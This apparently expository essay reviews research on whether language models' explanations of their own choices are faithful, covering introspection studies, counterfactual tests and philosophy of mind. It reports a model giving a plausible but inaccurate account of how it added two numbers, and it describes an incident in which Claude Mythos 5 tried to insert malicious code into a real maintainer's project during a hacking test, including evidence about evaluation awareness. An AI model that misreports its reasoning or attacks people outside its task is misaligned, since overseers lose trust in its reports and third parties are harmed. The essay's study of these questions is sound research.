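Barez and colleagues' example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 comes from the same study. Its researchers built a partial substitute for the network from features, traced how those features influenced one another, and used the result to form hypotheses about the original model.

To add the numbers, the model used two paths in parallel. One path estimated the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that worked like an entry in an addition table gave 5 as the last digit of the sum. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

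The researchers then gave the model the sum in a conversation and, after it answered 95, asked how it had reached that answer. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 tens. But when the researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

Part of the model's account was close to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the schoolbook method gets the tens digit by carrying the 1, whereas the path the researchers found gets it from an estimate of the whole sum. The account still justifies the answer well, since anyone can use it to confirm that 36 and 59 make 95. The model may have treated the question as a request to show how to get 95, as a teacher asking it might well intend.

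Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned from human text what people say when they describe a sum. That text didn't show it how to add within its own layers, so it had to develop a working method during training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) more cautiously says that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The suggestion fits the shared-theory account well because the schoolbook method is an explicit cultural rule for adding numbers, and a person asked to guess how Claude had done the sum would probably have described it too.

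But the researchers traced how the model produced "95", not how it produced the words "carried the 1". They showed that the explanation didn't match the processing they had found, and inferred that the model was imitating human explanations. Tracing the explanation too might have shown whether it drew on any part of the earlier calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. It could therefore have missed a carrying step. But there is good evidence that the addition-table feature influences what the model writes. The feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the sum was 36 plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending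 in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers call their examples "existence proofs". This one shows that a language model can give a fluent, mathematically valid account of its own working that misdescribes how it reached the answer. It involves one sum and a model released in 2024, so it can't show how often this happens. Addition is also an unusual test, because almost everyone learns the same method at school, and the model could repeat that method however it had reached the answer. Many reasons would sound plausible for the choice between two applicants, and the shared theory might not single out one.

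## Whether a model knows more about its choices than an outsider does

A model can explain its choices accurately by relying on shared beliefs about why people act, so accuracy alone does not show that it has special knowledge of those choices. The observer test measures whether the model explains its choices more accurately than an outsider with the same public information.

Whether a model knows more about its choices than an outsider does depends largely on who the outsider is. Someone who has watched the model make a hundred decisions is much harder to outperform than someone who knows only what the options were.

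### People choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports an observer test with 1,144 Americans, some of them choosers and some observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, using a table of nine attributes for each option, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. The researchers then asked how much each attribute had counted.

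To check the answers, the researchers fitted several models of decision-making to each person's choices, including shortcuts such as going by a single attribute. Only 40% of people had weighed and added up the attributes the way studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone did. Those studies may therefore have underestimated what people know about their choices.

The correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it, which made accurate reporting easier for them. When people who relied on a single attribute were excluded, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

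Each observer saw one chooser's decisions and estimated the weights behind them. Only the observers got a cash bonus for accuracy. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes, 0.17 below the choosers', and about 0.32 for films, 0.25 below the choosers'.

People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in background. This is evidence against the idea that the choosers' advantage came from private memories of house-hunting, or from theories about themselves that a stranger wouldn't share. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likelier explanation but accept that they haven't proved it.

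These results are compatible with the stockings study. The choosers were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they reported on attributes listed in front of them. The researchers shuffled which option appeared first, so any effect of position would have tended to cancel out, and they asked only about the weights of the listed attributes.

### Giving a model random preferences

Common beliefs are especially hard to rule out as the source of a language model's good explanations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (training the finished models further on a smaller set of examples) to have preferences that no common belief would predict.

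In the examples, the model chose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth was shopping for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute on which the options differed. An option's score was the weighted sum

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale, and each w is the character's weight for that attribute. The character always took the option with the higher score. Suppose, to simplify, that Macbeth cares only about natural light (weight 80) and ceiling height (weight −60). A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceilings scores 72 − 48 = 24. A condo with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34, so he takes the darker one with the lower ceilings.

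The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character. They estimated what the models had learned using logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a series of two-way choices. The estimated weights closely matched the original random weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

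In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a decision and to state only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Later they fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports of the weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 characters whose preferences they had never taught them. The table gives the correlations between reported and fitted weights.

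| Weights and who reported them | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reported by the original model without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, reported by the model that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught weights, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untaught weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

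Common beliefs can't explain the result in the second row. They would suggest that Macbeth wants light and high ceilings, but his weights were drawn at random and were just as likely to make him avoid them. The original models could rely only on such beliefs, and their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 leaves roughly three-quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained, so any one reported weight could be far off.

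The results for untaught preferences are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. One new character was Jean Valjean, who had to choose between cereals. A model's idea of what Valjean would want probably consists largely of common beliefs, which an outsider could share. The extra training may have taught the models to express those beliefs more accurately as numbers.

### What the reports might draw on

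Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a model to choose by certain weights might also have taught it to report them, and they don't claim that the models introspected. After enough examples of Macbeth picking low ceilings, a model might be able to state that Macbeth likes low ceilings the same way it can state that he was a Scottish nobleman. Its choices and reports would then both come from training, and the reports could be right without depending on anything that happens when the model chooses.

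*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is an instance of a more general problem, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. An experimenter changes an internal state and the model's report changes to match, but the intervention may have affected the report by a route that doesn't pass through that state.

The outsider in this experiment was also weak because the original models had seen none of the fine-tuned models' choices, whereas the human observers had seen the decisions they were explaining. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample a model's choices can estimate its weights, since that is how the researchers measured them.

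GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 examples, so each could have served as a stronger outsider for the other. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's fitted weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the reports would probably reflect what both models had learned about Macbeth rather than self-knowledge.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this kind of comparison with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The paper tested knowledge of language, where a model's internal preference is easy to measure because the probability it gives a sentence is the probability that it would produce that sentence.

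The researchers used pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured how much more probable a model found one sentence than the other, and separately asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. All the models beat chance by both methods, and most were accurate. But on the 294 pairs where the models differed enough to be informative, the strength of a model's stated preference correlated only weakly with the difference in its probabilities (at most 0.25). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The results were the same when the models judged which of two words better continued a passage, whether the passage was taken from Wikipedia or recent news, or made up of nonsense sentences or random strings of words.

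A model can use its knowledge of English to correctly label a sentence as grammatical without drawing on the probabilities that govern what it writes, so its answer can be accurate without self-knowledge.

The result is less direct evidence against Plunkett and colleagues, because a model could judge which sentence is better English without reporting anything about itself. Song and colleagues also tested models that had no training in self-report, and they allow that larger, closed models might do better. The more important lesson for method is that beating a very different outsider may show only that the two differ, since any model resembles itself more than it resembles other models.

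That objection applies to an influential earlier result. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of a reply would be. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict Llama's replies. Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies better than Llama did.

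Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by self-simulation, working out internally what it would reply and then reading off the second character. This would be an advantage over an outsider who can't run the model, but it would give the model access only to its reply, not to the reasons for it.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, have since found a similar advantage in models that were not fine-tuned for the task (p = 0.021). The models had to predict, for example, a particular word in a reply, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. These too are predictions of behaviour, and the outsiders were other models that were not nearly identical to the model being predicted.

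### Noticing an inserted concept

Another approach is to change a model's internal state without changing the text, so that an outsider who reads the conversation sees no evidence of the change. In Lindsey's best-known experiment, Claude models read in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, and they had to notice and name the concepts Lindsey inserted. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

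Singh and colleagues set two conditions for calling such a report introspection. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. The other, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation of another of the model's states, not merely from a state that triggers the right words. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew large could be highly reliable without representing its own states in this sense.

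Even the first condition rules out some apparent successes. In one line of research, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial encodings of the input words, before the network's layers had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels as well as the models did, so an outsider could work out the labels from the text.

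Inserting a concept meets the first condition by design. But a control by Singh and colleagues suggests that models may notice only that something is unusual. In this control, the researchers used only the prompt, telling a model that it was obsessed with a concept. When asked to choose between no intervention, an intervention through the prompt and an intervention on the activations, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and Qwen3 32B mostly chose "no intervention". The researchers couldn't run this control on the Claude models that Lindsey had tested. They also say that passing it would not establish second-order computation, for which they have no direct test.

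The second condition may be too demanding for someone who wants to know why a model chose as it did. Even a crude internal detector would serve an employer well if it made the model reliably report when the order of the applications had decided the choice. The employer would need to know only whether the mechanism would remain reliable in new cases.

Two studies suggest that the mechanism detects something quite unspecific. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" about 75% of the time. When the researchers stopped injecting the concept just before the reply began, the model detected injections about as often,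 but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people get a real signal that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. Part of the signal in the model may be a tendency to say yes. At one setting where the effect was strong, injecting a thought also led Qwen to claim in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

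Macar and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected thought. A group of features they call gates normally pushes the model to answer "No" when asked whether it detects one. An injected concept activates a very large number of other features, which each contribute a little evidence and together suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

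The original Gemma model, trained only to predict text, answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. Experiments with this and another open model indicate that the ability to detect injections comes from training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. This ability may also be stronger than models' usual answers suggest. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

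This mechanism resembles an alarm for irregular activity. Such an alarm would help little in the applicant case, because it is normal for one application to come first.

### Reports of reasons

Lederman and Mahowald say that self-knowledge of preferences may work differently from the detection of injections. Models' poor detection of injections therefore doesn't undermine the fine-tuning results, which bear most directly on reasons. Those results show that a model can report, with moderate accuracy, how heavily it weighs various considerations, even when common beliefs would give the wrong answer. If an employer asks a model how much leadership experience generally counts when it picks applicants, the answer may be informative, particularly if the model has been trained to make such reports.

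"Why did you pick A?" is a question about one choice, but Plunkett and colleagues estimated each set of weights from dozens of choices, and the models reported their weights without making a choice. A model could know that it generally gives leadership a lot of weight, cite this as its reason for picking A, and be wrong because A and B were nearly equal and the order of the options decided the choice. The evidence that people have an advantage over observers also concerns weights that held across a hundred decisions.

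The attributes that characters like Macbeth weighed were also ones a chooser would willingly cite. Binder and colleagues tested less respectable influences. They trained Llama to predict whether a hint, or a user asking "Are you sure?", would change its own answers, and trained GPT-4o to predict the same about Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would have given 50%. This is one comparison between models from 2024, and Llama could have had some access to its own tendencies without gaining an advantage over GPT-4o. But the result gives no reason for an employer who suspects that the order mattered to trust the model's answer over that of an outsider who has studied its choices.

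## How to test whether a stated reason made a difference

An employer who suspects that a model chose applicant A because of the order of the applications can swap them, run the model again and see whether it still picks A. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one factor and holds the rest fixed to see whether the choice changes. It doesn't require asking the model for an explanation. The employer can test the stated reason the same way, by deleting the line about A's leadership experience and seeing whether the model still picks A.

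### Swapping the applications and deleting the line

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the employer has to run each version of the prompt many times. Suppose 100 runs of each version give these invented results.

| A's application | Choices of A when A comes first | Choices of A when A comes second |
|---|---|---|
| With the leadership line | 80 | 40 |
| Without the leadership line | 78 | 38 |

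Moving A from second position to first makes the model choose A 40 more times in every 100, with or without the leadership line. Including the line adds only 2 choices in every 100, in either position. A model that explains its choice by citing leadership experience therefore leaves out position, which had 20 times the effect.

Even the 2 points may be noise. With so few runs, the results are compatible with the line having an effect anywhere from a loss of about 7 points for A to a gain of about 11. To measure an effect this small, the employer would need about 2,000 runs of each version. The effect of the order, however, is far too large to be chance.

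*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model not to favour the first candidate merely for appearing first. An employer who adds such a warning can test whether it works by swapping the order of the applications and checking whether the model's choice changes.

The employer asked about one choice, however, and these figures are averages. If every run were repeated with the same random draws but with A in second place, at least 40 of A's 80 wins would become losses, because A wins only 40 runs from second place. As many as 60 could, because B wins 60 runs in that order. So if the model picked A from first place, the probability that the order made the difference is between 50% and 75%.

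The same reasoning gives a range of 2.5% to 27.5% for the leadership line. Deleting it could have switched up to 22 of the 80 choices of A to B, if it also switched 20 choices from B to A. A small average effect is good evidence that a stated reason rarely matters, but it can't prove that the reason made no difference in a particular run.

### What an edit changes by accident

Deleting the leadership line also shortens A's application, so the employer should replace it with an equally long line about something else. Other side effects are harder to remove. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can respond to changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation that no human reader would think important, so the employer should also try edits that ought to make no difference. If rewording the request moves A's share by 5 points, a 2-point change after deleting the leadership line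 is very little evidence that the line mattered.

An edit can also leave in place the consideration it was meant to remove. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still labelled a text as positive or negative after researchers had deleted every word expressing a sentiment. Similarly, a model might infer from "store manager" in A's job history that A has led people. Deleting the leadership line would then change little, even if leadership weighed heavily in the model's choice. The deletion would also change little if another of A's merits was enough by itself for the model to choose A.

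Factors can also interact, whereas the usual tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. The model might give leadership a lot of weight when the job involves managing a team and none otherwise. An employer who tested the leadership line with only one job description would then be misled about how the model treats leadership in general.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduces the risk of unnatural edits by using real records. Its researchers asked models, for example, whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and then looked for other employees in the same dataset who differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer about the second employee, with and without reading its explanation of the first answer. The score is

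(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

so a score of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and 0 means that it didn't help.

Eighteen models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the results are only partly about explanations given after a choice.

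### Whether the order worked through the reason

Listing A first may have influenced the choice through the stated reason, by making A's leadership experience seem more impressive, much as position may have made the right-most stockings seem smoother. A mediation test checks whether the order changes the model's rating of that experience, and whether the rating affects the choice.

To run such a test, the employer asks the model to rate both applicants' leadership out of 10 before choosing. Suppose A averages 8 when listed first and 6 when listed second. The order evidently affects the rating, but the rating might still not affect the choice, because a model that already leaned towards A could rate A's leadership highly for that reason.

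The employer therefore has to set the rating directly. The employer keeps the order fixed, writes an 8 for A into some transcripts and a 6 into others, and lets the model choose. If A wins more often with the 8, the rating influences the choice. Next, the employer keeps the ratings fixed and swaps the order of the applications. If the gap between being listed first and being listed second shrinks from 40 points to 10, about 30 points of the order's effect passed through the ratings, assuming that a given rating counts equally in both orders.

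Given this result, the stated reason would still count as a motivating one. The model would have picked A because A seemed the stronger leader, and A would have seemed stronger because of the order.

This defense of the stated reason also has to explain why A won almost as often after the leadership line was deleted. If the model was responding to leadership, it must have found signs of it elsewhere in the application. Otherwise, the order of the applicants probably raised its opinion of A in general, and it could truthfully say that A seemed the better applicant, but not that leadership was the reason. Using separate ratings for leadership and overall merit, and setting each in turn, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

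A weakness of this test is that asking for ratings changes the task. Once a model has written "8", it can use that number when it chooses, whereas a model that chose without rating anyone may never have formed a comparable judgement. Any route from order to choice found with this test could therefore exist only because the model was asked for ratings.

### Changing the activations instead of the text

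Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test whether the order of the options made a difference without asking for ratings. They run the model with A first and record its activations. They then run it with A second, replace some of the activations with the recorded ones, and see whether the choice switches to A. If it does, the copied activations carried at least part of the order's effect. Repeating this at different layers and positions shows where in the network the order affects the choice.

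To test the stated reason, researchers would look for a pattern of activations that tracks how strong a leader each applicant appears to be. Because a network can represent a fact without using it, they would then weaken that pattern while leaving the text unchanged. If this lowered the model's score for "A" as the next word, that would be evidence that the model had relied on the pattern. Researchers used much the same method to alter the year in Claude 3.5 Haiku's journal citation.

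This method can also do more to explain a particular choice than repeated runs can. Researchers can recompute the activations from the original transcript, alter them at the point where the model produced "A", and measure how much the score for "A" falls, instead of inferring what happened in one run from an average over a hundred.

But a pattern that tracks leadership may also track general praise or the length of the application, in which case changing it changes several things at once. An alteration can also put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, just as a clumsy deletion can produce an application that no applicant would write. If the model's decision doesn't change, the researchers may have found the wrong pattern, or another part of the network may have compensated. Employers who use a commercial model generally can't run the test, because the provider doesn't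 give customers access to the activations.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

An employer can also ask the model, "What would have had to be different for you to pick B?" The answer is a counterfactual self-explanation, a model's claim about what change would have reversed its choice. If the model answers "A would have needed to lack leadership experience", it is predicting that deleting the leadership line would make it pick B. In the invented figures, that prediction would usually be wrong.

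*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions using a procedure adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). A model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change its label, and then labelled the edited version. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the label changed.

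The experiment covered ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one task, the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and in the other, whether one statement followed from another. The table gives the share of edits that changed the label, averaged over three wordings of the request.

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
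|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Whether a statement follows | Llama | 20% | 88% |
| Whether a statement follows | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The gains can't continue at that rate, and on film reviews Llama's 8-billion-parameter model already reached 90%, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter model.

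Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own predictions. But the larger models may just be better at editing. In the paper's example, a model rewrites a review calling a film "dull, predictable" as one calling it "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Nearly any reader would label the new review positive, so a model could write it without knowing anything about how it had labelled the old one. Two of the three prompts didn't tell the model that the original label was its own. The study did not include an observer test, which would check whether Llama's edits change Qwen's labels as often as they change Llama's. If they did, the scores would reflect a shared understanding of film reviews rather than self-knowledge.

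One prompt made the explanations look better but did not reliably make them more faithful. It asked the model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only those. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this prompt produced the most human-like edits, meaning the largest share fell on passages people had marked as evidence. For Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, that share rose from 43% with the plain prompt to 60%, but the proportion of edits that changed the label fell from 92% to 82%.

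With this prompt, the three largest Qwen models were less faithful on both tasks than with the plain prompt, but several smaller models were more faithful, and the overall average barely changed (63%, compared with 62% for the plain prompt). The most faithful edits usually came from the remaining prompt, which kept the original label and the request for an edit in a single conversation. So when a model agreed more closely with people about what the evidence was, it had not necessarily described its own decision better.

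A large edit can easily change a model's prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by asking seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, for the smallest edit that would reverse a prediction each had just made. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. The researchers collected predictions for every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where each model's answer switched.

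Unless asked for the smallest change, the models nearly always named one that reversed their prediction, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it set every feature to the maximum the task allowed in 46% of cases. Such an answer is correct but shows almost nothing about what o3 was weighing. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to make changes too small to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the share that succeeded fell from 97% to 36%.

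Mayne and colleagues checked whether the models' predictions were too erratic to describe. They reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Its predictions were stable, but it misjudged where they would change. Larger or more capable models did no better, unlike in the film review results. The difference may arise because models need only general competence to write a clearly positive review, but need to know something specific about themselves to find the point where their own answer switches.

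Training can make explanations more faithful, at least in small models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes experiments that added a word to a question. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about a colleague who stays late to finish a report might make the colleague seem to want credit rather than to be helpful. Before training, whether an added word affected the model's answer barely correlated with whether the explanation mentioned it. After the researchers rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning only the words that mattered, the correlation rose to as much as 0.66.

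The researchers also trained models just to say whether an added word had changed their answer, and the models became about equally good at that. But these models still struggled to mention the words when explaining their answers. A model can therefore have usable information about what influenced its answer and leave that information out of its explanation.

Even a model that passed all these tests might not be reporting on its own processing. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy mention the objection that such tests measure only consistency. A successful edit shows that a model's account of its behaviour agrees with its behaviour elsewhere, and a model could achieve that by having learned its own habits. Such consistency may be enough for an employer who wants to know whether B would have got the interview from first place.

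### A model told that its target was real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The model had repeatedly described the maintainer as simulated, so one possible excuse is that it attacked because it believed everything was part of a test.

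*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterfactual test of this excuse. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. The model worked from a summary of its progress, to which the researchers made up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was real and that the model was on the live internet. The edits did not lower the rate of attack, and the model continued in every run with all 16 in place.

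If the model had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, good evidence that he was real should have stopped at least some of the attacks. Two results suggest that the model had not ignored the edits. When the researchers questioned it separately, after only about four edits its usual answer was that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Text in the summary could evidently change the model's behavior, but learning that its target was real was not enough to stop it from attacking.

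The belief might have returned once the attack was under way. In the runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after each turn, and it increasingly answered that he was simulated, though nothing it had found seemed to justify the change. Another Claude model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs. It judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and supported a link in one. So even if the model sincerely represented its target as simulated, this may have been a result of the attack rather than the reason for it.

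The replay doesn't fully rule out the excuse. It was itself a simulation, and the model could have registered this without writing it down, although its written reasoning mentioned in only 9% of runs that its tools' results might be simulated. Researchers could get better evidence from activations, but only by changing them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post about a later model, Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often internal readings link awareness of a test to something the model does (43% of the transcripts it audited) but gives little idea of how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour. To test the excuse directly, researchers would have to suppress the part of the activations that represents being in a test and see whether the model still attacked.

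## Whether there is a fact about which reason produced the choice

Researchers can suppress Mythos 5's belief that its target was simulated without changing anything else only if that belief is a separate state in the network. Davidson's challenge depends on a similar assumption about people, since someone with two reasons could not act on just one of them unless the two could have separate effects. In 1990 three philosophers argued that some neural networks contain no such separate states. If language models resemble those networks, there may be no fact about whether a model picked applicant A for A's leadership experience, however well anyone tests it.

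### Alice's two reasons

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with how people ordinarily explain actions. Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, whom she expects to find there. Either desire could take her to the office. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether she went because of one desire, the other, or both. She may have gone only to see her assistant, even if she would have gone for the e-mail had she not wanted to see him.

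Inferences work the same way. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel has closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he concludes the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knows about the hotel, what he knows about the train, or both.

For this to make sense, beliefs and desires must have contents, such as *that the hotel is closed*, and must be able to cause actions and other beliefs. They must also be functionally discrete, so one can appear, disappear or take effect while the others stay as they are. Henry, for instance, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

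Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, lays out their argument in four steps, which in simpler words are:

1. Some networks have no separate parts that stand for single propositions.
2. So in these networks, the representation of a single proposition cannot cause anything.
3. But ordinary explanations require single beliefs to cause particular actions and inferences.
4. So if such networks are the best models of human thinking, ordinary psychology is false.

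The conclusion depends on human memory working like these networks. Ramsey and colleagues thought it too early to say whether it does, and they expected some readers to find the conclusion so absurd that they would reject the networks as models of the mind.

### What a small network knows about dogs

To illustrate the first step, they trained a network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Training adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little, correctly accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", although neither had been in its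 training set.

Each connection in Network A helps to store many propositions, and each judgement draws on many connections, so no separate part of the network records that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that information influenced a particular judgement. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many scattered ways, and no single difference corresponded to the new proposition, whereas a memory made of stored sentences would simply have contained one more sentence.

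They didn't think beliefs could be patterns of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own pattern. But a pattern lasts only while the network processes that input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. They also didn't think a belief could be the lasting disposition to produce a pattern, because the same connections underlie all of these dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

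The point about duration matters less for a hiring decision, because A's experience is in the prompt and the model has to represent it only while choosing. The model's tendency to give weight to leadership does have to last. The more pressing problem is whether leadership and A's other merits can have separate effects when the same units represent them all.

### Shared units, separate effects

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, read the 1990 argument as assuming that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is causally active too. They reject this assumption and offer a network as a counterexample. Egan describes the network as very simple and says an experimenter can add or delete a single representation in it, even though that representation has no separate location.

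A small calculation shows how shared units can have separable effects. Let L be A's lead over B in leadership and D be A's lead in having a relevant degree. Suppose two units carry both:

unit 1 = L + D  
unit 2 = L − D  
score for A = ½(unit 1 + unit 2) = L

If L is 3 and D is 2, the units hold 5 and 1, and the score is 3. Removing the degree changes the units to 3 and 3 but leaves the score at 3. Removing the leadership changes them to 2 and −2, and the score falls to 0. Both units represent the degree, yet it has no effect on the choice. Switching off either unit would not reveal that the degree has no effect, because each unit represents both merits. An experimenter has to change the two units together, in the right combination.

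A defender of the 1990 argument could object that leadership isn't really distributed here, since the sum of the two units encodes it separately. If so, a network can have functionally discrete states without a separate unit for each, and the question about A's leadership requires only that the states have separate effects. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the discovery of a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to show that such codes were likely and not merely possible.

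Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, have since partly shown this by changing one thing a model represents and finding that its output changes to match. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers altered its activations to "flip" the representation of one square, and the model then predicted a move that would be legal on the altered board. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the planned word "rabbit" changed the rhyme.

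Such results don't show that every consideration has its own state in the model. Later work on the Othello model suggests that it tracks the board with what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. A hiring model might similarly respond to the verb "managed", certain job titles and a confident tone without representing leadership itself. Researchers can also mistake a rough correlate for what they are looking for. For example, probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

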